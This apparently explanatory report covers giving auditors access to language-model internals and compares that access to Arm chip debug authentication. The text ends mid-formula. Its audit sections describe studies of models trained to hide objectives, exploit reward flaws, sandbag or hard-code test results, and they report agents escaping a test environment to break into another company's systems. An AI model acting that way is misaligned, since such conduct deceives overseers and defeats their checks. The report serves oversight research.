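# Controlled Access to Model Internals for Interpretability and Audit

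## What a model's internal states are and how they can be reached

Controlled access to model internals means letting someone inspect, and sometimes alter, what a neural network computes while it runs, with limits on what that person can reach and a record of what they did. These networks are mostly large language models, which power chatbots and AI agents. A company that trains such a model usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access to its outputs. Researchers who study how the model works want to see more than its outputs, and so do auditors, the people or bodies that examine a model to check claims about it. The company worries about its trade secrets and its users' privacy. Chip makers have faced a similar conflict for decades over who may use a processor's debug port, which lets a tool inspect the inside of the chip.

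### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use the prompt "The capital city of France is", which a competent model continues with "Paris". To see how the model makes this prediction, we need to follow only the last token, "is".

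The model begins by looking up "is" in a large table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a vector, typically some thousands of numbers. That vector goes through the layers one after another. Each layer performs two computations and adds both results to what it received:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of a step called attention, and f(l) is the output of a small feed-forward network, which many authors call an MLP. The equation leaves out position coding and some normalisation. Any such computed value, or a vector of them, is called an activation. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, researchers treat the succession of hidden states as one running sum, called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a highway that carries information from input to output.

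Attention uses the hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward network uses only the current token's. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives equations for both. Each layer contains many attention heads. Each head multiplies the hidden state of "is" by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the hidden state of every token so far by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each. The attention score for a token is the dot product of the query and that token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax function turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and the head mixes the values in those proportions. If "France" gets a high score in some head, information from the position of "France" passes into the hidden state of "is". Someone who can read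 the scores can tell which positions a head drew on, but not what information it took from them.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model generates new tokens, so the serving software stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, and reuses them. The cache holds a processed version of the whole conversation so far, but it is easy to overlook when considering which internals someone could access.

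After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a learned matrix, the unembedding matrix, to produce a score called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities, and the software picks a token. Ordinary users see only that token. Some hosting services also return the highest logits or the logarithms of the top probabilities, with cutoffs that vary by provider, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on detecting what further training has changed in a model.

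A model does not need to compute gradients to answer users. Computing them requires choosing a quantity, such as the logit of "Paris", and working backwards through the computation. This backward pass, which training uses constantly, gives the rate at which the quantity would change with a small change to each activation and weight. An auditor who wants gradients is therefore asking for an extra computation, whereas hidden states are already computed when the model produces an answer.

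The weights are the learned matrices in these steps, along with some smaller learned terms. They stay the same for every prompt and user, whereas hidden states, attention scores, cached keys and values, and logits are specific to one input and disappear quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence an investigator might want after an AI incident by how quickly it decays. Activations and the key-value cache come first because the chip may overwrite them within a single request, and the paper calls recovering them "largely aspirational" with current tools. Weights are near the stable end.

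Anyone with a model's weights and architecture can recompute every internal state for any input. Reading internal states does not directly provide the weights, although enough readings may reveal some of the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, lists activations, attention patterns, gradients and embeddings under "model internals" in its inventory of what auditors might ask for, and gives weights a separate entry.

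### Reading and writing

The simplest use of a hidden state is the logit lens. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the lens takes the hidden state from a middle layer and puts it through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix as though it came from the last layer. The result is a list of the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. The lens can mislead. Rai and colleagues report that in the early layers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, it often just returns the input token. The lens needs read access to a hidden state and one piece of the weights. A model holder unwilling to release that piece could do the multiplication itself and send back the result.

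A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that someone trains to detect a single property from activations. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, some containing Python code and some not, saves the hidden states, fits the classifier and tests it on texts it has not met. Read access is enough. What a successful probe establishes is that the information is present; whether the model uses it is another matter, and Rai and colleagues insist on calling such results correlational. A failed probe can also be informative. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, imagine an auditor who fears that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had presented as conservative or liberal, that would count for more than a stack of well-behaved transcripts. (It might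 also mean that the classifiers were too weak.)

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for discovering features, meaning directions or patterns in the activations that track a concept, without naming them beforehand. Models seem to store more features than an activation has dimensions, so that one number responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small network that spreads an activation h of d numbers over a longer list f(h), and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. Its training minimises

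‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises switching on many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. If all goes well, each entry ends up tracking one concept, and a person or another language model labels it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. All this takes read access, on a far larger volume of activations than a probe needs. There is a variant, however, in which researchers put the rebuilt activation back into the running model and train the autoencoder to leave the model's output unchanged. That variant needs write access too.

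Activation patching tests whether a component of a model has a causal effect on its output. In the version Rai and colleagues describe, the researcher runs "The capital city of France is" and saves the activations, then does the same with "The capital city of Italy is", which yields "Rome". The researcher then runs the Italian prompt again, replacing the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved value from the French run. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component's activation helps produce the answer. Putting an Italian activation into the French run instead tests whether the model can still answer correctly without the component's normal contribution. The method requires read access to save activations and write access to replace them.

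Ablation is a related but cruder method that replaces the activation with zeros or an average. These values may never have occurred in training, so performance could drop just because they are unusual. An average is less arbitrary than zeros but can have the same problem. If the normal activations lie around a circle, for example, their average is the centre, where none of them lies.

Gradients can make some of this work unnecessary. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate, for all components at once, the effects that patching would measure one component at a time. A model holder who forbids changes to internal states but supplies gradients therefore still lets users estimate much of what patching would show.

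Steering uses the same kind of write to change how the model behaves. Someone finds a direction in the activations that goes with a trait or topic, using a tool such as a probe or an autoencoder, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs. The residual stream makes this practical because later layers work from the same running sum, so the addition carries forward. Steering needs write access for every token it is supposed to affect. It is hard to distinguish from patching by permission alone, because both replace one vector with another and the operation doesn't show whether the purpose was diagnosis or control.

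### Black, grey and white boxes

Policy documents on AI audits usually describe access in terms of boxes, a vocabulary from security and software testing, and seldom mention hidden states. As Casper and colleagues define the terms, black-box access lets a person choose inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). Grey-box access is limited access between these two, such as access to input embeddings, neuron activations or sampling probabilities. Casper and colleagues also define outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. This kind is separate from the black-to-white scale, since an auditor could have all of it and still be unable to send the model a prompt.

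The literature uses "black-box" fairly consistently, but not "grey-box". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, illustrate grey-box access with log probabilities. *Diff Mining* classes its method as grey-box because it uses the output logits and no model internals, which would exclude activations from grey-box access. Casper and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They name activations in their definition, but their table of techniques gives sampling probabilities as its example of grey-box access and marks interpretability as impossible at that level.

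*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) nearly separates reading a model's internals from changing them. It classes observing neuron activations as grey-box access, and viewing and changing internal states as white-box access. But it also classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, although fine-tuning changes the model itself. The 2024 paper, which Stephen Casper also co-wrote, did not class fine-tuning as grey-box.

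Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in yet another sense. Their typical grey-box investigator is a firm that has deployed another company's model. It has the logs, the prompts, the documents the model can consult and the traces of its tool calls, but no access to internals such as activations. An evaluator with grey-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it may read many activations without ever seeing a deployment log.

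Definitions of "white-box" access also vary, mostly over whether it includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* and the forensics paper include it, Cen and Alur say white-box access typically leaves it out, and Casper and colleagues classify it as "outside-the-box" access. Each usage makes sense for its authors' particular purpose, but a contract or regulation that promises "grey-box access" guarantees almost nothing definite.

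A better practice is to name what a person can reach. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) does this with numbered levels. Level 0 is the model's output, level 1 adds the logits, level 2 adds the activations of the last hidden layer, and each further level adds the layer before it, back to the first. The scale covers only what an auditor can observe, so it can't describe access that allows changing an activation. A full description also has to name the operation, such as reading the logits, reading and writing the hidden states at layer 20, or copying the weights. The rest of this report describes access in this way and uses the colour terms only where a source does.

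### Who holds the weights

A model holder is the organisation that has custody of a model's weights and runs the model. It can let an auditor read every activation by giving her a copy of the weights. She can then run any experiment she likes on her own machines, but the model holder has to rely on her honesty and her security. The model holder can also keep the weights and let her read every activation through a system that checks each request. This is mediated access. Casper and colleagues call a strong form of it "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run arbitrary procedures on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

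When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without downloading it, a limited commercial example of remote access. They also describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on those, and submit the finished tests to be run on the real model and data. An auditor could also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, with unrestricted use of the weights but no means of taking them away. Casper and colleagues cite on-site inspections of nuclear facilities as the precedent.

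Mediation protects the holder but also gives it a good deal of power over the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for secure environments that stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, so that it cannot prepare for them. The terms of access matter just as much. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices on what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external investigation of the incident. The researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

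Auditors differ in how independent they are. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation being audited, from external auditors, whom it hires, and from third parties it has not hired, such as regulators or journalists. Different parties may also hold different parts of the material an auditor needs. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example, a financial advice firm deploys an outside supplier's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the model provider has the weights, and the regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs.

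On a live system, the hidden states and the key-value cache are computed from what a user typed, so reading them reveals something about that user, and writing to them may change the answer the user gets. An auditor can mostly avoid this problem by running her own test prompts on a separate copy of the model. If she needs to examine the deployed system on real traffic, her arrangement with the model's holder also affects users who had no part in making it.

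## What access to internal states adds to an audit

Most companies would rather not share their models' hidden states, so an auditor who asks for them needs a reason why more test prompts wouldn't be enough. Casper and colleagues gave one in 2024, when outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, relied almost entirely on prompts and outputs.

### Why behaviour may not be enough

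A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Testing can find failures, but without further assumptions it can't rule them out on untested inputs. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

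With access to a model's internals, an auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. She can also disturb the hidden states directly, which may trigger failures that her prompts would not have reached. Fine-tuning may bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Someone who thoroughly understood a model's computations could predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs. Real assurance would come from that understanding, which nobody has for a large model. Casper and colleagues called scaling up this kind of analysis an open challenge, and they described white-box access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

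Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, add the premise that a model may suppress a hidden objective whenever it is under test. Its test record would then match that of a model with no such objective, and an auditor couldn't tell the two apart however many tests she ran. They argue that governments increasingly ask for assurance that such objectives are absent. They compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and concluded that the most serious safety claims in it presuppose evidence that outside verifiers can't currently obtain. They call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the test.

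The paper claims less than its title suggests. It accepts behavioural tests as evidence about bias, robustness within stated bounds, and the presence of a capability, but not as evidence that something is absent, mainly that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

Critics can reply that aviation and medicine also rely on probabilistic evidence from tests. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit the conditions an aircraft or a medical device will meet, and that advanced AI has no comparable limits yet. Critics can also point to AI control, which designs a deployment so that harm stays bounded even if the model is misaligned. Hidden objectives would matter less if that worked. Seth and Sankarapu respond that control bounds the risk only while the deployment rules hold, whereas some laws require evidence about the model itself. This is a fair point, but a legislature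 could change that requirement.

The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence may be just as fragile. A probe may be tracking the wrong thing even if another laboratory can reproduce its result exactly. They would therefore require agreement among a probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If a pilot of this scheme failed, they say, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

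It would be a mistake to think the objection stops there.

 

An auditor can read activations only for the inputs she runs, so the problem of finite queries still applies. After reading the hidden states on 10,000 prompts, she still hasn't read them on the next one. The two models in the thought experiment must differ somewhere inside, but to find the difference she has to know where to look and what it looks like. The argument shows that behavioural evidence falls short of proof, but how much access to internals adds has to be measured.

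### Three audits at different levels of access

Goyal and colleagues measured what access to internal states adds by treating an audit as a prediction problem, with a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They varied three resources: the level of access, on their numbered scale from the output inward; the number of queries; and the number of parameters in the probe, a proxy for computing power. For each combination, they trained a probe on labelled examples and scored it on examples not used in training. Contour lines on the resulting surface of scores join combinations that give equally good audits. An auditor can trade one resource for another where a contour slopes, but where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

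The probe has one block for each level of access. When a new level becomes available, the earlier blocks stay frozen, and training adjusts only the new block and a small layer that combines the blocks' outputs. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds. Their contour plots show the best of the 64 runs on the test set, which somewhat overstates how well every combination performs, though a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

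Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the prediction for input x, and A marks the group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, given enough of them.

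The second task was to catch a developer who cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The simulated developer picked the nearest input on which the classifier reached the opposite decision with similar confidence.

Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every response a suspicion score, s. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half:

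AUROC = P(s_manipulated > s_honest) + ½ P(s_manipulated = s_honest)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking. At 0.90, a detector ranks one in ten pairs of a bad case and a good case in the wrong order. AUROC does not reflect how common the bad cases are, so it can make a detector sound more useful than it is. Seth and Sankarapu cite deception probes with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 that catch 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten of those flags would be false alarms.

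When the probe had access only to the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of probe size or number of queries, because the prediction alone does not reveal which input produced it. Averaged over probe sizes and query counts, adding the logit raised AUROC by 0.08, then the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input and plausibly keeps information that later layers lose. Even with all of these, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, although that average includes some very small budgets. The simulated developer cheats only by handing over real activations from the wrong input, and a developer who forged the activations themselves might be harder to catch.

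### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from the public dataset Liars' Bench. In the part they trained on, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. Higher levels of access added an eight-number summary of the reply's log probabilities, then hidden states from six depths, starting 97% of the way through the network.

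| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 is calculated by subtraction, using the gain of about 0.17 that Goyal and colleagues report. Across all budgets, the first hidden layer the probe could see added 0.13, and each later layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

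A company that refuses to open any hidden layer could therefore offer thirty times as many transcripts and leave the auditor almost as well off, at least on this task. The value of that trade depends on the model. With the reply text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. On Mistral, the probe also kept improving with access to deeper layers, and more data could make up for the missing hidden layers. The hidden layer may not account for all of the gain attributed to it, since recording the output probabilities in more than eight numbers might have closed part of the gap.

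The same probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, models that changed an answer under similar pressure, and models that contradicted their established self-description. With all the data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers it was about chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Probes did best on the changed answers when they had only text and log probabilities, and adding hidden states made them modestly worse. Extra transcripts lowered the average AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included hidden states.

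A plausible explanation is that the probe detects instructions to lie as much as it detects lies. Every lie in training followed such an instruction, and the hidden states of the reply may carry traces of it. Llama's results fit this explanation because its performance held up best on the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

This is a problem for Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot, which would require a probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios kept out of its training. A probe could pass easily or fail badly depending on which scenarios the verifier kept back. There are also no labelled examples of a hidden objective that nobody has discovered.

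### Models that lose the signal

The contrast between Mistral and Gemma also raises doubt about whether every model has the wanted information in a form that a probe can read. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied a simpler property than lying, namely whether a model's prediction of a token is worse than its confidence suggests. He trained linear probes on middle-layer activations to detect this, then measured how well their scores tracked prediction error after controlling for the model's top output probability and the length of the activation vector.

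With the controls applied, the correlation between probe score and error on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw signal on average. Much of what a simple probe finds in the hidden states is therefore confidence that an auditor could have read from the output probabilities.

The remaining signal varies a good deal from model to model. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes that share a training recipe, six configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Those runs differed in size by a factor of 3.5, so size doesn't explain the loss. The signal was present at the earliest point he measured, and training then erased it while the model's predictions kept improving. In Llama,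 the signal was similarly present in the 1-billion-parameter model but missing from the 3- and 8-billion ones.

Carmichael's title is broader than this evidence supports. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet their results differ, so the training recipe must matter as well. Three Pythia runs are also weak evidence for a general rule. A model can also lose this signal while others stay readable. For example, Goyal and colleagues' lie probes worked well on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, at least for the kind of lie they had trained on.

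Still, the signal has some practical value where it survives. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed, while flagging 20% of answers. But if the signal doesn't survive, a probe can detect nothing even when the property is present. An auditor therefore needs evidence that her probe could have detected the property in that particular model before she counts a negative result as a finding.

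### Auditing games

Researchers can test what access to internal states adds by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing who finds it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving outputs.

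Seth and Sankarapu cite this game as their positive case for interpretability, yet they describe the losing team as the one "denied data access". The teams differed in their access to both the weights and the training data. Someone who can search the training data may find documents that reveal the objective, without examining any activations. To separate the effects of weights and data, the experimenters would have needed teams with the weights but no data and teams with the data but no weights, preferably several of each. They couldn't rerun the game with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

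A later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This supports the premise about concealment, but the failure of output testing doesn't by itself show that internal access works.

AuditBench replaces the human players with an AI agent so the experiment can be repeated. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All of them then had further training not to reveal the behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku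 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. None of the three best tools touched the model's internals:

- Letting the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
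- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Forcing the opening words of the model's reply raised it to 51.6%.

In all three cases, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did about as well as plain chat.

Tools that used internals did less well. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, did better, as did one form of steering. But steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads. Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, internal tools raised average success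 from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Internal tools look more useful in some individual cases. One version of the model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It also found it in 15 runs using forced openings with the auxiliary model's help. No internal tool helped with the version that favoured Anthropic researchers. The agent could identify that bias when the model wrote the user's messages, because the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic.

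AuditBench is a fair test of how well this agent uses these tools, but a weaker test of internal access itself. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle all worked from activations on 50 generic prompts, at one layer each, whereas the best black-box tools came with a prompt writer that the agent could direct. The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. On a model that cheats at impossible coding tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have investigated those features. The techniques that performed best need control over the raw prompt, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give but a model holder can grant without exposing any hidden states.

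The planted behaviours are a weak point of all such tests. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged in ordinary training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a bias in the other direction. They took 80 models from an existing test suite, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule, and retrained them from the same starting model with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the better the logit lens became at recovering its rule. In a second suite of 19 models, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A benchmark built from damaged models can therefore make one internal tool look worse than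 it is and another look better.

### Which questions justify internal access

An auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap, or to show that a model can do something dangerous, should usually ask for more queries before asking for activations. Showing that a model can't do something is harder. If the auditor suspects sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), good behaviour on tests is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and fine-tuning access is a reasonable request.

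An auditor has the clearest reason to ask for internals when she doubts the holder's reports. Binary outputs can't show whether the holder has substituted one response for another, and in experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to the layer nearest the input still helped when all the other layers were already available. One late layer is worth asking for when she is checking for known kinds of lie, especially if labelled transcripts are scarce. Current probes give her little basis for clearing a model of unfamiliar kinds, whichever internal states she can read.

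People most often justify internal access as a way to find hidden objectives, but the evidence for this use is the most mixed. Training data and control over the raw prompt seem better to request first. Read access helps an auditor find leads that she can then test by talking to the model, as the case of the sceptic of AI regulation shows. If she finds no hidden objective, neither the transcripts nor the activations justify certifying that the model has none.

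Before agreeing on which layers an auditor can access, the parties should also run a trial on the model in question, ideally on a copy with a planted behaviour. An auditor of Mistral would have far too little information if their access were based on what worked on Gemma.

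## How chips control who may debug them

Once a model holder and an auditor agree on what the auditor may read, they need a way to enforce the agreement on both sides. Chip makers already build systems that enforce this kind of limit. An engineer needs to see inside a processor to find out why its software fails, but a thief with the same access could copy the secret keys stored there. Arm, which licenses processor designs to chip makers such as Qualcomm, has published its controls down to the individual bits.

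### What a debug port does

JTAG, the best-known debug port, began as a way to find bad solder on circuit boards. In the 1980s, test probes could no longer reach some of the boards' connections. The Joint Test Action Group formed in 1985 to design another way to test them, and its interface became an industry standard in 1990. JTAG gives a chip up to five extra pins and passes data through them one bit at a time. Chip makers have since built software debugging tools on top of it. Few consumer products have a visible JTAG connector, but the wiring often remains on the circuit board, where people use it for reverse engineering.

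Debugging an Arm processor through such a port usually starts with halting it. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), the processor stops running its program and saves its current status and the address where it should resume in special registers. (Registers are small, fast stores that hold the values a processor is working on.) The debugger then feeds the processor instructions that can read or change registers and memory. When the debugger signals a restart, the processor reloads the saved status and resumes from the saved address. The debugger can also change both saved values, which lets it send the program to a different address.

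Engineers usually want to choose when a program halts. A breakpoint halts the processor when it is about to execute the instruction at a chosen address. A watchpoint halts it when the program uses the data at a chosen address. Single-stepping halts it after every instruction. To find the code that corrupts a counter, an engineer would set a watchpoint on the counter's address and, when the processor halts, see which part of the program had just used the counter.

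All of this is equally useful to an attacker. Arm's *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022) warns that an unprotected port lets outsiders copy a device's firmware (its built-in software), read its cryptographic keys, alter the firmware, and use the device to attack other devices connected to it. Some older systems require a password, which Arm considers inadequate. Software debuggers may need no extra authentication because the operating system confines them to one application, but a hardware port needs its own protection because it gives access below the operating system.

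### Four switches

Arm's controls rest on two distinctions, one of which is between invasive and non-invasive debugging. In *Understanding the Security of ARM Debugging Features*, Ning and Zhang define debugging as invasive if it can control the processor as well as observe it, and non-invasive if it can only observe. Halting the processor and setting breakpoints are therefore invasive, while counting events and recording which instructions ran are non-invasive.

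The other distinction is whether the processor is in a secure or a non-secure state at the time. Many Arm chips have a feature called TrustZone, which lets a processor run in either state and divides memory the same way. Only a processor in the secure state can reach secure memory. A phone might run its apps and operating system in the non-secure state and keep fingerprint data in secure memory.

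Together these give four combinations, and Arm's traditional design has an electrical signal for each. The table's definitions come from *Debug*, a documentation page by Microchip, which makes chips based on Arm's designs. The last column shows what changed in Debugv8p4, a later revision of the debug architecture.

| Signal | What it originally enabled | From Debugv8p4 |
|---|---|---|
| DBGEN | Invasive debugging, non-secure state | Still a separate permission |
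| NIDEN | Non-invasive debugging, non-secure state | Observation is always enabled |
| SPIDEN | Invasive debugging, secure state | Now decides observation too |
| SPNIDEN | Non-invasive debugging, secure state | No longer a separate permission |

The switches were not fully independent. In the non-secure state, turning on either DBGEN or NIDEN enabled observation, so anyone who could alter the processor could also observe it. A manufacturer could still allow observation without alteration in either the secure or non-secure state.

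The newer design mostly removes that option. Arm's reference entry for the register that reports these permissions, *DBGAUTHSTATUS_EL1, Debug Authentication Status Register* (2026), gives permission to watch secure software the same value as permission to change it, so an engineer can no longer get one without the other through this interface. A further extension adds two more protected states, Realm and Root, and couples their permissions in the same way. Arm's older chips are therefore a better hardware precedent for read-only access to protected internals than its newer ones.

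On the non-secure side, the change fixed a problem with closing the external debug port. In a mailing-list post about Arm's debugging hardware, Cui (2019) asked about manufacturers that close the port by turning off both DBGEN and NIDEN. A reply confirmed that on older designs this also stops a device from tracing its own software. Chips with the newer tracing extension avoid the problem because non-invasive debugging is always enabled. The older signals controlled a type of access regardless of who wanted it, so blocking outsiders at the port also blocked the device's own developers.

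### Unlocking a chip

A chip with every invasive debug signal off is hard to attack through its port, but it is also hard to repair. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), or ADAC, specifies how the right person can turn the signals on. Even on a locked chip, a small mailbox can stay open for unlock requests. The engineer's equipment, which Arm calls the host, sends messages to the mailbox, and a trusted program on the chip deals with them:

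1. The host asks to begin. Before that, it may ask for details such as the chip's family, serial number, life-cycle stage and supported signature methods.
2. The chip replies with a challenge, a 256-bit value that should be random.
3. The host sends a chain of certificates, starting with the root.
4. The host sends a token, which lists the permissions it wants as a string of 128 bits. A signature covers both this list and the challenge.
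5. The chip checks the chain and the token, works out which permissions to grant, and sets its debug signals to match.

The challenge stops anyone from recording a successful unlock and replaying it later, because the old token carries a signature over the old challenge. For small chips that can't generate good random numbers, Arm allows weaker challenges that mix in values such as a serial number and a counter, as long as the challenges differ between devices and between attempts.

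The certificates show that the token's signer is authorized to request debug access. Each one contains a public key and the limits on what the holder of the matching private key may unlock. The manufacturer's root key signs the next certificate, that certificate's key signs the one after it, and the last certificate's key signs the token. The chip checks the chain against the root public key, or a hash of it, which the manufacturer stored on the chip in advance. The chain lets the manufacturer keep the root key, its most sensitive key, on a machine with no network connection and give factories and repair firms more limited keys, rather than use the root key daily to sign every token.

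A certificate can also be limited to one family of chips, one individual chip, one stage of a device's life, or devices that carry a value chosen by their maker. The life-cycle stages run from assembly and testing, through the loading of secrets and secured use by customers, to decommissioning, and there are also stages for debugging. A stolen factory certificate limited to assembly and testing therefore does not work on a device from a shop. The chip rejects the whole request if any restriction does not match the device or if two certificates in the chain contradict each other.

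ADAC protects the chip from whoever is debugging it but gives that engineer little protection. The host gets no proof that it is connected to a genuine chip. Arm also leaves encryption of the connection out of the specification and assumes that both ends keep their keys safe.

### A technician who asks for too much

In one use Arm has in mind, a technician connects diagnostic equipment to a device and gets a token from an online service. Suppose the device is a payment terminal that keeps restarting. The technician wants to halt the non-secure software and look through its memory. She thinks the fault may be in the secure software, so she also asks to observe that, but her repair firm's certificate covers only the non-secure software.

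The chip calculates what to grant as follows:

granted = (requested AND allowed AND adjustable) OR (fixed AND NOT adjustable)

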